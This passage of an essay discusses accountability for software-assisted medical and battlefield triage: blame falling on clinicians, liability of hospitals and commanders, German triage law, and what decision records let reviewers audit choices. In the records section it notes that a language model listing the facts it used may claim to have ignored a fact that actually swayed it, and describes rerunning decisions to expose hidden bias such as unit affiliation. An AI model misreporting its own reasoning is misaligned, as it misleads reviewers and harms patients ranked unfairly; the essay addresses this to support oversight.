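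The clinician is the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the record. Suppose a program sorts 240 patients during an eight-hour shift, and one doctor has to approve every recommendation. The doctor has at most two minutes for each patient. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the doctor can check only 48 patients, or one in five. If 24 recommendations are wrong and the doctor chooses which to check at random, they will see about five of the errors and approve the other 19 without a proper check. An inquiry that looked at just one of those 19 cases would find that the doctor had approved an obvious mistake.

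Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies accidents involving automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Clinicians can also be blamed whichever way they decide. A nurse can be faulted on the record for rejecting correct advice if they override the program and the patient deteriorates, or for failing to supervise it if they follow bad advice.

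Another risk of matching a machine to an individual medic is that, after a bad decision, a hospital or army could argue that the machine only did what the medic would have done. But a medic who answered some probes last year has not decided anything about today's casualty. They may not have known that the machine would use their profile this way, and they might have changed their mind on seeing the patient. Someone who approves a machine's use can share responsibility for its decisions, but a medic should not be blamed just because the machine resembles them.

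Dividing responsibility among several parties can leave a patient with nobody to complain to. In civilian care, the hospital should answer to the patient first, because it chose the program, decided how many staff would supervise it and has access to the records. It can then recover costs from the developer if the developer was at fault. In the armed forces, the natural equivalent is the commander who approved the machine and its target. Neither arrangement excuses a clinician who had the time, information and authority to prevent harm.

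Freeing doctors from a triage rule can also remove legal protection, as in Germany. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's analysis, warns that the end of section 5c affects doctors' risk of criminal liability. Doctors no longer have to follow the section's criterion, but they also can't cite it in court to justify a decision.

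### Records that let someone review a decision

A record that contains only the chosen patient and a written explanation is not enough to show who caused a bad decision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests language models with a more structured format, in which the model must list the permitted facts it used, the forbidden ones it ignored and the rule that justified each decision. In one medical example, the correct decision is to prioritise an anxious patient with an oxygen saturation of 89%, under a rule for saturations below 92%. Another patient feels generally unwell but has a saturation of 98% and meets none of the criteria, so the correct decision is to wait.

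A reviewer can quickly check whether the rule fits the facts. But the model writes the list itself, and a model can claim to have ignored a fact that influenced its choice. The record therefore has to contain enough for someone else to run the decision again:

- The information the program received about each patient, with the time it arrived and anything missing.
- The other patients who were waiting, and the staff, beds and vehicles available.
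- The version of the program, its instructions, alignment target, thresholds and legal limits, and who approved them.
- The score for every option, including the rejected ones, and the result of any random draw.
- What the clinician would have done before seeing the recommendation, if they recorded it, and how long they had to respond.
- What the clinician actually did, why they overrode the program if they did, and what happened to the patients.

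Details of the other patients matter because triage means deciding who is treated first. Leaving someone with a broken leg for an hour looks negligent in a quiet department, but it looks sensible after a train crash, when other patients have more urgent injuries.

A reviewer can test whether a fact influences a decision by changing only that fact and rerunning the decision. Suppose a machine sends a medic to a soldier from the medic's own unit before a soldier from another army. The reviewer reruns the decision 50 times with the original record, and the soldier from the medic's unit comes first in 46 runs. The reviewer then swaps only the two soldiers' affiliations, and the same soldier comes first in 12 runs. Their wounds are the same in both versions, so affiliation is influencing the order, even if the machine's explanation doesn't mention it. The same method can test whether a stigmatising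 label in a hospital record affects a decision.

Reviewers also need to look for patterns across many decisions. They should include cases nobody complained about, because a patient who waited too long may never learn that someone less ill went first.

Medics under fire can't fill in forms, so the machine has to keep most of this record automatically. Armies already must record information about the wounded. The ICRC notes that a force holding wounded enemy soldiers must pass certain details to the soldiers' own country, so that their families don't count them as missing. A log of treatment order would serve a different purpose, but it could use some of the same information.

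Some reviews also need to happen while the decision can still change. An inquiry six months later can lead to a corrected threshold or compensation for a family, but it can't help a casualty whom a machine wrongly tagged as expectant. The first available medic should receive the record for that tag, with the facts behind the tag and the time of the last check, so that they can reassess the casualty.
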